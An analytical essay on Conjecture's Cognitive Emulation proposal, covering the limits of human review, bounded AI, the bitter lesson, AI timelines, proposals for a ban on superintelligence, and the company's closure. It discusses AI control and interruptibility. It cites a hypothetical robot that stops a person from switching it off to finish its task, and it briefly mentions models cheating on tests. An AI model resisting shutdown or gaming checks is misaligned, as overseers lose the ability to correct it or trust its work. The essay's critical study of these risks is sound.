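A thousand copies of a human-level system, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 worker-years of thinking in a calendar year if they kept human working hours. If they ran nonstop, they would do about 438,000, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. None of them would need to be cleverer than a good employee. For comparison, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction and factory work.

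Leahy accepts part of this. He told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm would be superhuman in some ways, since it wouldn't sleep or have emotional problems. When Greenberg questioned the phrase "no smarter than human", Leahy replaced it with "solves problems the way humans solve them". That limits the system's methods, but not how much work it does or how fast. His rule that a CoEm shouldn't be able to invent anything von Neumann couldn't have invented doesn't limit these either. He didn't say how long von Neumann would have, and people with ordinary human brains got from clay tablets to nuclear reactors in about five thousand years.

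Human abilities also change. One reader of Conjecture's February post pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until someone invented positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. He added that anyone who looked into Einstein's mind without knowing classical mechanics would have understood nothing. A thousand fast copies of a human-like system could develop new notations and shortcuts. A person might be able to learn each step, and the record of the steps might be complete, but a reviewer would need years of study to follow it.

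Speed also gives people less time to intervene. If a supervisor is away for 16 hours, a copy running at 100 times human speed runs unsupervised for the equivalent of 67 days. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a March 2025 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz treats the ability to intervene as half of the problem. He wants people to be able to limit a system's effects and also to interrupt them, both inside and outside the area where it works. The larger the possible effects, the surer people need to be that they can stop the system in time. His scheme assumes that people will notice trouble before it becomes unacceptable, which is a much safer assumption if the system works at their pace.

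Ordinary human failures would also become frequent. Suppose a typical worker does something disastrous, such as giving a dangerous recipe to the wrong person, once in 10,000 working years. At a firm with 50 employees, this would happen about once in 200 years. The thousand copies would do it ten times a year, and each disaster would be of a familiar kind.

Even if people knew what one copy could do, they wouldn't know what a thousand could do together. Leahy argued in the same interview that a great deal of human thinking happens outside the brain, in tools, institutions and social networks. If he is right, the copies' abilities would depend heavily on how people organised them. Mateusz similarly distinguishes a model's abilities from those of the "joint system" around it. Giving a model tools and running it in a loop can expand what it does, while monitoring its reasoning can restrict it.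 He argues that the joint system's abilities are what matter for safety.

### What would enforce the limits?

Conjecture's rules forbade swarms and kept a person in the loop, so a builder who strictly followed them would never run a thousand copies unsupervised. But the components wouldn't prevent it, because a program that can run once can run a thousand times. Few people would call 20 copies reading 20 websites a swarm, and Conjecture never said how many copies would count as one. Leahy hoped that one person could work like a thousand AIs, which suggests a high number. That hope is compatible with the rules only if the thousand AIs carry out steps that somebody else has chosen.

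Keeping a person in the loop is a more definite rule, and it has a large cost. Suppose the system works *s* times as fast as a person, and checking its work takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would need to do it. If work waits for the check before continuing, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*c* + 1/*s*).

If checking a step takes a tenth as long as doing it, one reviewer gets the output of roughly this many people:

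| What the reviewer checks | One copy at 100 times human speed | A thousand such copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 9 | 10 |
| One step in 10 | 50 | 100 |
| One step in 100 | 91 | 990 |

A reviewer who checks everything gains almost nothing from the other 999 copies. To get the output of 990 people, she has to leave 99% of the steps unread. Hiring more reviewers helps, but checking all 100,000 worker-years would take about 10,000 of them.

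Anyone who pays for a thousand copies will therefore be tempted to check less. Mateusz describes this temptation in his account of an older proposal, "Tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky put forward in 2012. Karnofsky imagined AI that would work like Google Maps, calculating and recommending but leaving every action to a person. Critics raised three problems:

- People who control a tool can often get more out of it by letting it act, so they have a reason to bend the rules.
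- The line between a tool and an agent is vague, so they can obey the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose.
- A capable enough system may find that acting independently helps it reach the goal its user gave it.

Mateusz thinks limiting a system to a narrow area of work reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. The second problem applies especially to Conjecture's rules, because an employee who clicks "approve" 400 times an hour still counts as a human in the loop.

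Builders could rely less on rules by leaving out certain abilities. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* suggests limiting each module's memory, computing power and communication, and using a coordinating model that hasn't been trained on code. When the coordinator needed software, it would write a specification in English, and a person or another model would build the program. The coordinator couldn't quietly rewrite its own limits, but it could still specify a program that would, so someone would have to read its specifications carefully enough to notice.

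None of this stops the owner from removing a limit. Leahy conceded that changing a few variables could make a CoEm superhuman, so outside enforcement would also be necessary. A reader of Conjecture's post thought that a ban on an AGI doing anything you couldn't pay an employee to do might make a good law because it was simple to state. But this law would let an AGI write 100,000 persuasive letters, since a rich enough client could pay 100,000 employees to write one each. The law would also have to limit the number of copies of the system and the hours they worked, and inspectors would need a way to count both.

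### Too weak to help, or too strong to trust?

One of the harshest comments on the Conjecture post came from someone who had heard a Conjecture employee describe the plan as a human-level system that was safe to run at human speed. He replied that anyone who wants one human-level worker at human speed can hire a person. One such worker couldn't solve alignment, he argued, or his readers could have solved it themselves. A thousand workers at a thousand times human speed might be enough, but he considered that a completely different AI system and believed Conjecture had no idea how to align it.

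He is right about both extremes, but he doesn't consider the cases between one worker and a million. Suppose 300 people work on alignment, and each gets the output of ten people while still checking every step. They would do 3,000 researcher-years of work a year, and nobody would have to trust an unsupervised swarm. This would help a lot if alignment mostly needs more of the work that researchers already know how to do, but less if each project has to wait for the results of the one before. Checking may also take much more than a tenth as long as doing the work by hand when the work consists of new ideas rather than experiments or code.

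A second option is to give large numbers of copies only work that people can check easily. Mateusz takes roughly this position. He says that builders must understand a field well before they can set limits on a system working in it, and that alignment research fails this test because people understand it poorly and mistakes could be very harmful. He would still allow bounded systems to do parts of the research that people can reliably oversee or verify. For example, a thousand copies could search for a mathematical proof while a small, trusted program rejected every invalid one. That would be useful and fairly safe, but the safety would come from the checking program. An opaque model could do the searching equally well, so there would be little reason to emulate human thought.

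Another reader thought the gap between an AI that is very helpful with alignment and a very dangerous one was probably quite small. He didn't explain why, but the two would share some skills. A researcher who tests whether a model is deceiving people has to think of good ways to deceive them, and one who secures a computer system has to know how to break into it.

Mateusz gives the best reply to this, which is to treat each ability as a separate dimension instead of treating ability as a single quantity. There may then be a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are good enough at some things to provide most of the benefits people want from superintelligence, but too poor at others to cause a catastrophe. One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on small lab-grown tissues. It would need to read the literature and design experiments, but it must not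 understand people well enough to manipulate them or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, already has a profile like this, since biologists find it extremely useful and it won't cause a catastrophe by itself.

It is less clear that builders can choose such a profile for a system that reasons about many subjects. Mateusz points out that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after someone explained how. It also did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks. These gaps suggest that a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen them, and Mateusz acknowledges that they may not last. A builder can't treat a weakness as a limit if the next round of training might remove it. The evidence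 from people is also mixed. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, yet someone with dyscalculia may find arithmetic very hard and otherwise have normal intelligence. Mateusz lists whether the zone exists at all among the questions he can't answer.

A commenter on his essay was more pessimistic. He wrote that an AI would ideally reason very well in a narrow field and badly about general problems, such as how to take over the world. He thought it would be hard, given what people currently know, to build the narrow ability without the general one.

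CoEm has an additional difficulty, because a good scientist can usually also argue, lie, make long-term plans and use a computer. These are much the same abilities that Mateusz would forbid his laboratory assistant. A complete emulation would have all of them at a human level and could use them at a hundred times human speed. Conjecture's library of narrow modules looks better in this respect, since nobody would need to include a module for persuasion. But Conjecture also wanted a process that could build a module for any task a human can do, including persuasion, so the limit would depend on which modules people asked for.

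### Are people a safe model?

A system with exactly human abilities is reassuring only if humans are reasonably safe. In the discussion under the Conjecture post, Wei Dai doubted that they are because of how AI companies behave. Another reader replied that food had at least become safer. A later comment gave the counterexample of food companies that had started adding sesame, which is dangerous to people allergic to it, so that nobody could hold them responsible for failing to keep it out.

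The people who made that decision presumably understood that allergy rules exist to protect people with allergies. CoEms in the same jobs, with the same instructions, would probably make the same decision. They would then pass Leahy and Alfour's litmus test, because the company would behave just as it did before. The test only compares a CoEm with the person it replaces, so it can show that the CoEm is no worse but not that the arrangement was safe to begin with.

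One commenter's main objection was that just creating more human-like minds would give the present economic and political system more brainpower without fixing any of its problems. He also thought humans were a poor template because they are hard to understand, slow to give up mistaken beliefs, easy to manipulate and often unethical, and more intelligent people don't seem much better. He wanted designers to aim for something better than human from the start.

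He got two replies. One commenter said that some people, or groups of people, are trustworthy and clear-headed, so it should be possible to build CoEms that resemble them. The commenter with a background in neuroscience argued that builders would have far more control over a CoEm than anyone has over a person, because they could read and edit its connections, wipe its memory, restore an earlier state and run it through the same test many thousands of times. That control is a substantial advantage, but it would make a CoEm safe for different reasons than humans are, and Conjecture had wanted the reasons to be the same.

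In the Conjecture post, Leahy and Alfour relied on people's familiarity with human failures, not on human virtue. People can use that familiarity without a theory of why most people behave well. Masons similarly built stone arches for many centuries before anyone could calculate the forces inside them, by copying proportions that had held up before. Copying works only if the copy includes everything that keeps the original standing, and a mason without a theory can't be sure what that is.

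Leahy told Clearer Thinking that human society is stable because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. If Superman wanted to dig up a mountain, he said, nobody could stop him. A person's relative weakness isn't part of how they reason, so emulating their reasoning won't reproduce that weakness. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* likewise attributes much of human safety to the barriers that keep individuals from doing great harm. A reader who worried about fast, self-copying human minds thought most of them might be safe, but added that perhaps "power corrupts".

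Familiarity is therefore a good argument for trusting one CoEm that does an ordinary job at about an ordinary speed. But when one person directs 100,000 tireless and obedient workers, the closest familiar case is a dictator with a perfectly loyal civil service, and history gives little reason to feel comfortable about that. Another problem, which Leahy and Alfour describe in their 2024 roadmap, is that as a bureaucracy grows more complex, it gets harder to find anyone responsible for what it does.

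A CoEm could improve on humans here. In the roadmap's example, somebody at Facebook adds a line of code that reduces the popularity of users from an ethnic minority by 10%. A court could find that line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it. If the same bias arises inside a neural network, everyone involved can blame the algorithm. A thousand copies of a CoEm that followed readable instructions would leave better evidence than most government ministries do, but that evidence would prevent harm only if somebody checked it in time.

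### Can reasoning do without values and desires?

A loyal civil service of this kind would be less worrying if its members wanted nothing for themselves. Conjecture gave no evidence that builders could leave out emotions, values and desires, although philosophers and psychologists have long studied the question.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason can tell you that the kettle is hot, but you pull your hand away only because you dislike being burned. If Hume was right, builders of a human-like system could in principle keep the reasoning and replace the desires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a similar claim about machines, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree with Hume and think reason can provide its own motives. Hume's view is more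 convenient for Conjecture, but it is also one of the main reasons people fear AI, because it implies that a highly intelligent system needn't care about anyone.

Some medical cases suggest that people, too, can lose their motivation and still be able to think. In the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. Left alone, they might sit for hours doing nothing and, by their own account, thinking about nothing. They could still do a task when somebody gave them one, and some scored normally on intelligence tests. These patients are much like a CoEm as Leahy describes it, a reasoner that has no goals of its own and relies on the user to supply the will.

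Antonio Damasio, another neurologist, described patients whose cases support the opposite conclusion. A man he called Elliot lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he felt very little, and his career collapsed. He could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or subject. Damasio asked another patient to choose between two dates for an appointment, and the man compared them for almost half an hour. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

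Damasio concluded that emotions help people decide by marking some options as good or bad before they have worked through the consequences. He and his colleagues tested this with a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card, but occasional heavy losses meant that players lost $250 for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card but had smaller losses, so players gained $250 for every ten. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, often after their skin had begun to show signs of stress when they reached for the bad ones. Patients with damage like Elliot's kept choosing the bad decks. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later found that healthy players usually knew which decks were better and could say so. The players may have relied on that knowledge, so the game is weaker evidence for Damasio's theory than it first appeared.

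Brain damage also rarely removes one function cleanly, so these cases don't establish what an engineer could build, but they do show that the difficulty would lie in the small decisions within a task. A user can choose a CoEm's overall task, just as Damasio chose the appointment. But a research project involves thousands of decisions like Elliot's, about what to read next, which odd result to pursue and when to give up. A user who made them all would be doing most of the research. Poincaré thought a sense of beauty guided mathematicians to the ideas worth pursuing. A CoEm's builders would have to find out what such feelings contribute and provide a substitute.

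Herbert Simon argued in 1967 that any system with several goals and limited time needs a way to interrupt what it is doing when something more urgent comes up, and that emotions do this for people. A program can have an interrupt without feeling fear. But builders who wanted a system without emotions would have to replace them with something that serves the same function, which is a much larger project than leaving them out.

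A system without feelings can still resist its users. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Leahy gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot has no will to live, but it calculates that it can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it stops the person who reaches for the button. The goal came from the user, as it would in a CoEm. Conjecture would have to argue that a CoEm doesn't pursue goals in this way, but a system carrying out a long project has to keep choosing steps that bring the result closer.

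People seldom pursue a goal as relentlessly as the robot, and Leahy attributed this partly to laziness. He quoted a friend who compares humans to wind-up toys that optimise for a certain number of steps and then stop. Greenberg instead said that people have many drives that limit one another. Someone who wants money also wants to rest, protect their children and avoid hurting strangers. Leahy agreed that most people's care for others matters a great deal, and said that nobody knows how to put such drives into a machine.

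On either account, some of the desires Conjecture planned to leave out help keep people safe. Speedrunners had been a reassuring example of human flexibility in the February post, but in June Leahy used them to explain why AI is dangerous. He expected AI systems to resemble speedrunners more than lazy humans, because developers build them to get high scores and see no reason to make them tired.

A builder could use explicit limits in place of the restraint that tiredness and conscience put on people. For example, an AI research assistant might stop after 200 steps or £50 of computing time, and ask for permission before contacting anyone. People could read and test these limits, which they can't do with a colleague's conscience. A spending limit is easy to write, but an equivalent of conscience is much harder because, as Greenberg suggested, nobody can list in advance everything an AI shouldn't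 do while trying to make money.

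## Could cognitive emulation keep pace with mainstream AI, and why did the project end?

Leahy and Alfour admitted in February 2023 that cognitive emulation was the slower path to powerful AI. Being slower matters for safety as well as sales, because building a carefully bounded system does nothing to restrain the opaque systems that other companies build.

Their comparison of Deep Blue with AlphaZero gives an idea of how much more work it can take to build a system that people can explain. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues worked on Deep Blue and its predecessors for about 12 years, and grandmasters helped them tune a formula that scored positions on some 8,000 features. DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and it later lost only six of 1,000 games against it.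 Hsu's team could explain why Deep Blue rated one position above another, but DeepMind's researchers built AlphaZero without being able to explain its ratings.

In their 2024 roadmap, Leahy and Alfour explain why capabilities outpace understanding in AI but seldom in other fields. Engineers who add features to ordinary software without understanding it eventually get stuck because every change breaks something else, which Leahy and Alfour call "software senescence". Early chemists who didn't understand their materials risked poisoning themselves or causing explosions. In most fields, then, people have to understand more before they can do more. Developers of neural networks can improve their systems without understanding them better, by adding data and computing power, so their understanding falls further behind.

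The contrast shows the drawback of CoEm's rule that builders must understand an ability before adding it, but it is slightly oversimplified. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, generalised this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, by a large margin. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, some researchers built speech recognisers from what they knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but these lost to systems that used statistics and much more computation.

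Sutton thinks researchers keep repeating the mistake because building in knowledge improves the system straight away and is satisfying to do. Later the system stops improving, and the knowledge may even hinder further progress, while computing power keeps getting cheaper.

If hand-built structure helps a system as much as ten times more computing power would, a rival whose computing power doubles every two years will catch up in about six and a half years. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate the advantage would last less than two years, probably less time than the builders spent creating it.

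People now apply the lesson well beyond chess and speech. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI's safety and alignment team in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn recordings of brain activity into text. According to NDTV Profit's *After AI, Mind Reading Is The Next Big Thing For Silicon Valley*, she argued that Conduit must collect far more recordings than academic researchers ever have, and presented this as the bitter lesson applied to brains. Like Conjecture, Conduit is interested in human thought, but it plans to predict thoughts from data without first writing down how people think.

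If Sutton is right, CoEm looks like a clear example of what to avoid. He warns against building our ideas of how minds work into AI systems, because he considers the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex".

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that machine learning still relied on human ingenuity. The networks that transformed computer vision worked well partly because their designers had built them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so they didn't have to learn this separately for each position. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't help Conjecture much. The designers supplied one fact about images and left the network to learn the rest, whereas a CoEm's builders would have to supply a whole procedure for reasoning.

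Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, objected that many fields have little data, so people have to fill the gap with assumptions about how the world works. His argument suits CoEm better, because there are few examples of scientists choosing good problems. But nobody yet knows enough about how scientists choose problems to supply the assumptions.

The later history of chess programs supports hand-built structure more than Sutton's essay does. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 to evaluate positions, and in February 2024 they deleted the last of the hand-written evaluation formula. That change fits the bitter lesson, but they kept their hand-written search code, and the combination has usually beaten Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. An opaque network inside a readable search is roughly the arrangement Conjecture wanted. However, the search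 doesn't resemble a grandmaster's thinking, and the developers accept a change to it if it wins more games in testing, whether or not anyone can explain why it helps.

A builder could also accept Sutton's lesson and still want a CoEm, because the lesson is about which methods perform best, and Conjecture was willing to give up some performance for predictability. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of Leahy's public statements, notes that in 2024 Conjecture expected a CoEm might be worse than the best chatbots at some creative tasks but more reliable at carrying out fixed sequences of steps. A bank that processes a million payments a day might well prefer the more reliable system. Such software can be commercially viable, but it won't stop anyone else from building something more dangerous.

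Sutton doubts that language models are a pure case of his lesson. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they use enormous computing power but also contain a lot of human knowledge absorbed from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, the components available to a CoEm builder would become less humanlike as they improved.

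### Ten years or five?

One commenter on Conjecture's February post estimated that the project would take 10 to 15 years, but expected mainstream AI to become dangerous in about five. He or she also thought a few million dollars was far too little funding. Another reader wrote that he would have liked the plan much more seven years earlier, and that it would now take "huge miracles" to finish in time. A reader trained in neuroscience had supported brain-like AI as a strategy until late 2022, when he looked harder at how few obstacles seemed to remain between ordinary machine learning and dangerous systems. He still thought brain-like AI was a good bet in itself, but feared that there wasn't time.

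Somebody answered the pessimists by citing the sequencing of the human genome as evidence that a project can start late and still catch up. The public project began in 1990 and the private company Celera started eight years later, but both announced drafts in June 2000. Celera caught up because it had a faster method and could use data that the public project had already released. Conjecture also started late, but it admitted that its method was slower.

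Later measurements support the shorter of the two forecasts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, a few weeks after Conjecture's post. In May 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, over 270 times as long. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks of that length, and performance on its tasks is not the same as performance in an office. Even so, given an increase of that size, a method that needs 10 to 15 years is unlikely to keep pace.

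Task length doesn't measure danger, but developers now report dangerous abilities too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, the highest on the company's own risk scale. The announcement came three and a half years after the commenter's five-year forecast. The commenter hadn't defined "dangerous", so nobody can judge the forecast strictly right or wrong, but it was closer than most predictions about AI and, if anything, allowed too much time.

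The other half of the forecast is untested. Conjecture worked on CoEm for about three years and never published an emulation of a serious piece of human work. That doesn't show whether the project needed 10 to 15 years or would never have succeeded.

The cost estimate also looks sound. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022 and had at least 22 employees by the middle of 2023. If each cost $200,000 a year, including computers and an office, the money would last about 27 months. Keeping that team for 10 to 15 years would cost $44 million to $66 million. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million. A CoEm company wouldn't have to match that, because it could rent models others had trained, but it would still have to pay people for years before it had much to sell.

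Meanwhile, opaque models began to take over the alignment research that Conjecture had wanted CoEms to do. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues were trying out such models as alignment researchers. It remains unclear how good they are at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave questions from unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

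Opaque models seem to lack judgement about what is worth finding out and when a result is convincing. CoEm's builders hadn't found a way to write this judgement down either, so they had no advantage there. They could still argue that CoEm would be easier to trust. A model that cheats on tests may also cheat in safety research, and people could catch this more easily if they could follow its steps. But a laboratory that needs help this year will use an opaque model, because there is no CoEm assistant to use.

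### Why the plan needed a ban

A CoEm that is slower and more expensive to build could still matter if the competition stopped. Readers asked in 2023 whether Conjecture was counting on that, and Leahy and Alfour answered in their 2024 roadmap by assuming that society chooses not to build superintelligence. They refer to *A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and three co-authors published in October 2024, for how society might do so.

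Miotti had worked on policy at Conjecture before he founded the campaign group ControlAI. *A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. Governments would first ban the development of superintelligence for 20 years, then set up international institutions strong enough to make the ban last. They would develop transformative AI only after that, using a proper science of how it works to keep it under human control. A project that takes 10 to 15 years fits within a 20-year ban but would be hard to fit into a shorter one, so the pessimistic forecast is more compatible with the roadmap than it first appears.

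Leahy had been asking for milder measures since 2023, when, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, he proposed three to the House of Lords: make developers as well as users liable for damage, cap the computing power used in a single training run, and test whether developers can shut down a powerful system after deploying it. The cap would hold back his competitors more than his own company, which planned to build with small models.

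Liability would work differently, by making it more expensive for companies not to understand their systems. The roadmap compares AI companies to chemical companies that pollute a river while other people drink from it. Leahy and Alfour blame technology companies for killing SB 1047, a California bill that, as they describe it, would have made developers liable when AI caused more than $500 million of damage. Many companies did lobby against the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom made the final decision when he vetoed it in September 2024.

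Suppose an opaque system earns its owner $50 million a year more than a CoEm would, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. A company that doesn't have to pay for the damage will choose the opaque system. Making it liable for all the damage should change that choice, because the expected damage is $200 million a year. But a company worth $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year and the opaque system is still more profitable. Insurance requirements could close part of the gap between the damage and what the company can pay. Neither liability nor insurance would work for the disaster that worries Leahy most, human extinction, because no one would survive to make a claim.

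This explains why people who expect such a disaster ask for a prohibition. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* asks for one, and in September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026), a newsletter article hostile to both bills, quotes TIME as reporting that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one. It also quotes Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who advises ControlAI and wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other countries for a worldwide ban. Miotti conceded to TIME that a national law does nothing about development elsewhere, and two bills are still very far from the world that the roadmap assumes.

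Even a successful ban on superintelligence might not have saved CoEm, because it would have left today's opaque models on the market. Those models are already good enough to compete with almost anything Conjecture could have sold, and customers would still have compared price and quality. For CoEm to win that comparison, governments would also have had to require companies to show how their systems reach decisions, at least in fields such as medicine or credit. Regulators would have had to reject explanations that a model makes up afterwards.

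The 2023 edition of *Shallow review*, a yearly survey of who is working on what in AI safety, also gave a political reason for building CoEm, which was that a bounded tool would make it easier to ban unbounded systems. This is plausible, since governments found it much easier to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer once manufacturers had substitutes. But CoEm would have to exist before it could help win support for a ban, and Conjecture needed the ban to have time to build it.

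### Conjecture after its first year

Leahy founded Conjecture partly because EleutherAI's volunteers struggled to sustain long safety projects, as *Lessons from Connor Leahy* recounts. Paid staff could sustain such projects, but venture capital funds usually last about ten years, and their managers hope to see signs of growth well before then.

Conjecture started with eight people in March 2022 and, besides doing its own research, ran Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers. That November, its *A retrospective after 8 months of work* said that many of the staff had worked harder in this period than ever before. The company admitted that it had put too much effort into its essay on language models as simulators, because experienced researchers already thought in those terms. In a comment, Ben Pace appreciated that Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) distinguished between shipping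 things they liked and making progress on alignment.

Three months later they announced CoEm. The company lost time and many of its interpretability researchers because of the change of direction. One of those who left was Lee Sharkey, the lead author of a December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's tangled activity into simpler features. Other laboratories adopted the technique in 2023, and it became one of the standard tools for studying the internal workings of language models. The replacement model that Anthropic used to trace Claude's arithmetic is closely related to these networks.

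One reader had predicted something like this in 2023. He wrote that small organisations are valuable when they make components that others can attach to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with interpretability. He thought CoEm had no connection to anyone else's work, so it would matter only if it succeeded spectacularly. Another reader replied that since nobody knew how to solve alignment, a proposal that was really different and not obviously bad deserved credit, and that other people would neglect this kind of gamble. The reply is sensible as a policy for the whole field, but the first reader gave better advice for a company with enough money for two or three years, and the evidence so far supports his view.

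The company also had to sell products, and in early 2023 it released Verbalize, a speech-to-text service. Outside observers found it easy to use but apparently no more powerful than OpenAI's free Whisper model, though they knew of no careful comparison. They estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products. Transcription doesn't require human-like reasoning or bounded abilities, so this work could fund the research but did little to advance it.

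In June 2023 a group of anonymous critics published a long assessment of the company. They judged its research so far to be low quality, with unclear assumptions and selective evidence, and thought it had hired too fast and had no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. They also attacked Leahy's trustworthiness, relying in part on confidential sources whose accounts outsiders can't check. They said less about CoEm because there was less to judge, but they called it extremely ambitious and doubted that it was tractable. They suggested that if the details were too dangerous to publish, the company could show them to a few trusted researchers.

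Conjecture responded to a draft of the critics' assessment, saying it was much more excited about CoEm than about the earlier work, which took up most of the assessment. That was a reasonable point, since a company may learn from a bad first year, but readers can't give much weight to excitement about results nobody outside the company has seen. Some of the critics' advice also went beyond their evidence. One reader, who agreed with parts of the assessment, objected that telling alignment researchers not to join a company requires very strong grounds, and that anyone who believed in CoEm could reasonably choose to work there.

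The suggestion about trusted reviewers was the most useful because it offered a way to test Conjecture's claims without publishing its methods. Three or four independent researchers, bound to secrecy, could have tried to break a component and announced only whether they had succeeded. If Conjecture had arranged such a trial before announcing in 2024 that its building blocks worked perfectly, people would have had some reason to believe the claim.

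By the end of 2024 the company had moved CoEm to the last phase of the roadmap, after the programming tools that it could hope to sell. *Shallow review* listed CoEm again that year, now as a programme for building cognitive software that would, in its final stage, partly emulate human reasoning. In 2025 the company changed direction again, towards a product. In March 2026 Leahy announced the closure and said that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US director.

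### Why it closed

Leahy gave his account in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, in his newsletter *Expedition to the Far Lands*. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary that draws on it, presents the 2025 product pivot as a case where funding constraints and commercial competition redirected safety research. The summary's wording may simplify Leahy's own view, but it fits the rest of the record. The company had a small budget, investors who expected a return, and rivals with several hundred times its resources, some of which gave comparable products away.

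The increasingly capable models that posed the danger also put commercial pressure on Conjecture. Customers who wanted to automate office work in 2023 needed a lot of surrounding software, because a language model on its own lost track of long tasks. Conjecture sold tools for writing that software. As the models improved, customers could hand over larger tasks with less structure, and each new release from OpenAI or Anthropic made part of a tool like Tactics less necessary. A company selling such tools can keep up for a while by renting the better model, but then its customers are mostly paying for the model.

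Leahy had also come to think that he could do more important work in policy. He still wanted technology to serve people, but the same summary reports his view that technology had outrun the institutions meant to govern it, and that better engineering would not be enough unless those institutions caught up. His move follows naturally from the roadmap. If a technical plan can succeed only after governments ban superintelligence, and they haven't done so, someone who believes in the plan has a strong reason to work on the ban.

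None of these reasons involves a failed experiment. Conjecture published no trial results, good or bad, on whether a CoEm leaked, exceeded its limits or matched a person's reasoning. Money, time and strategy are enough to explain the closure without supposing that the researchers had found the idea to be impossible.

The closure is still weak evidence against CoEm, because a method that worked well would have been easier to sell. Suppose someone had given CoEm a 20% chance of working, and thought a small company like this would close within a few years 60% of the time with a sound method and 90% of the time with an unsound one. The closure should lower their estimate from 20% to about 14%. The drop is small because start-ups often fail even when the science behind them is sound.

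The closure ended the only team that had organised its work around the whole proposal, and any unpublished results were lost. Other groups' projects cover parts of the programme, such as OpenAI's sparse networks and the voting system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, but neither tries to make a machine reason as a person does.
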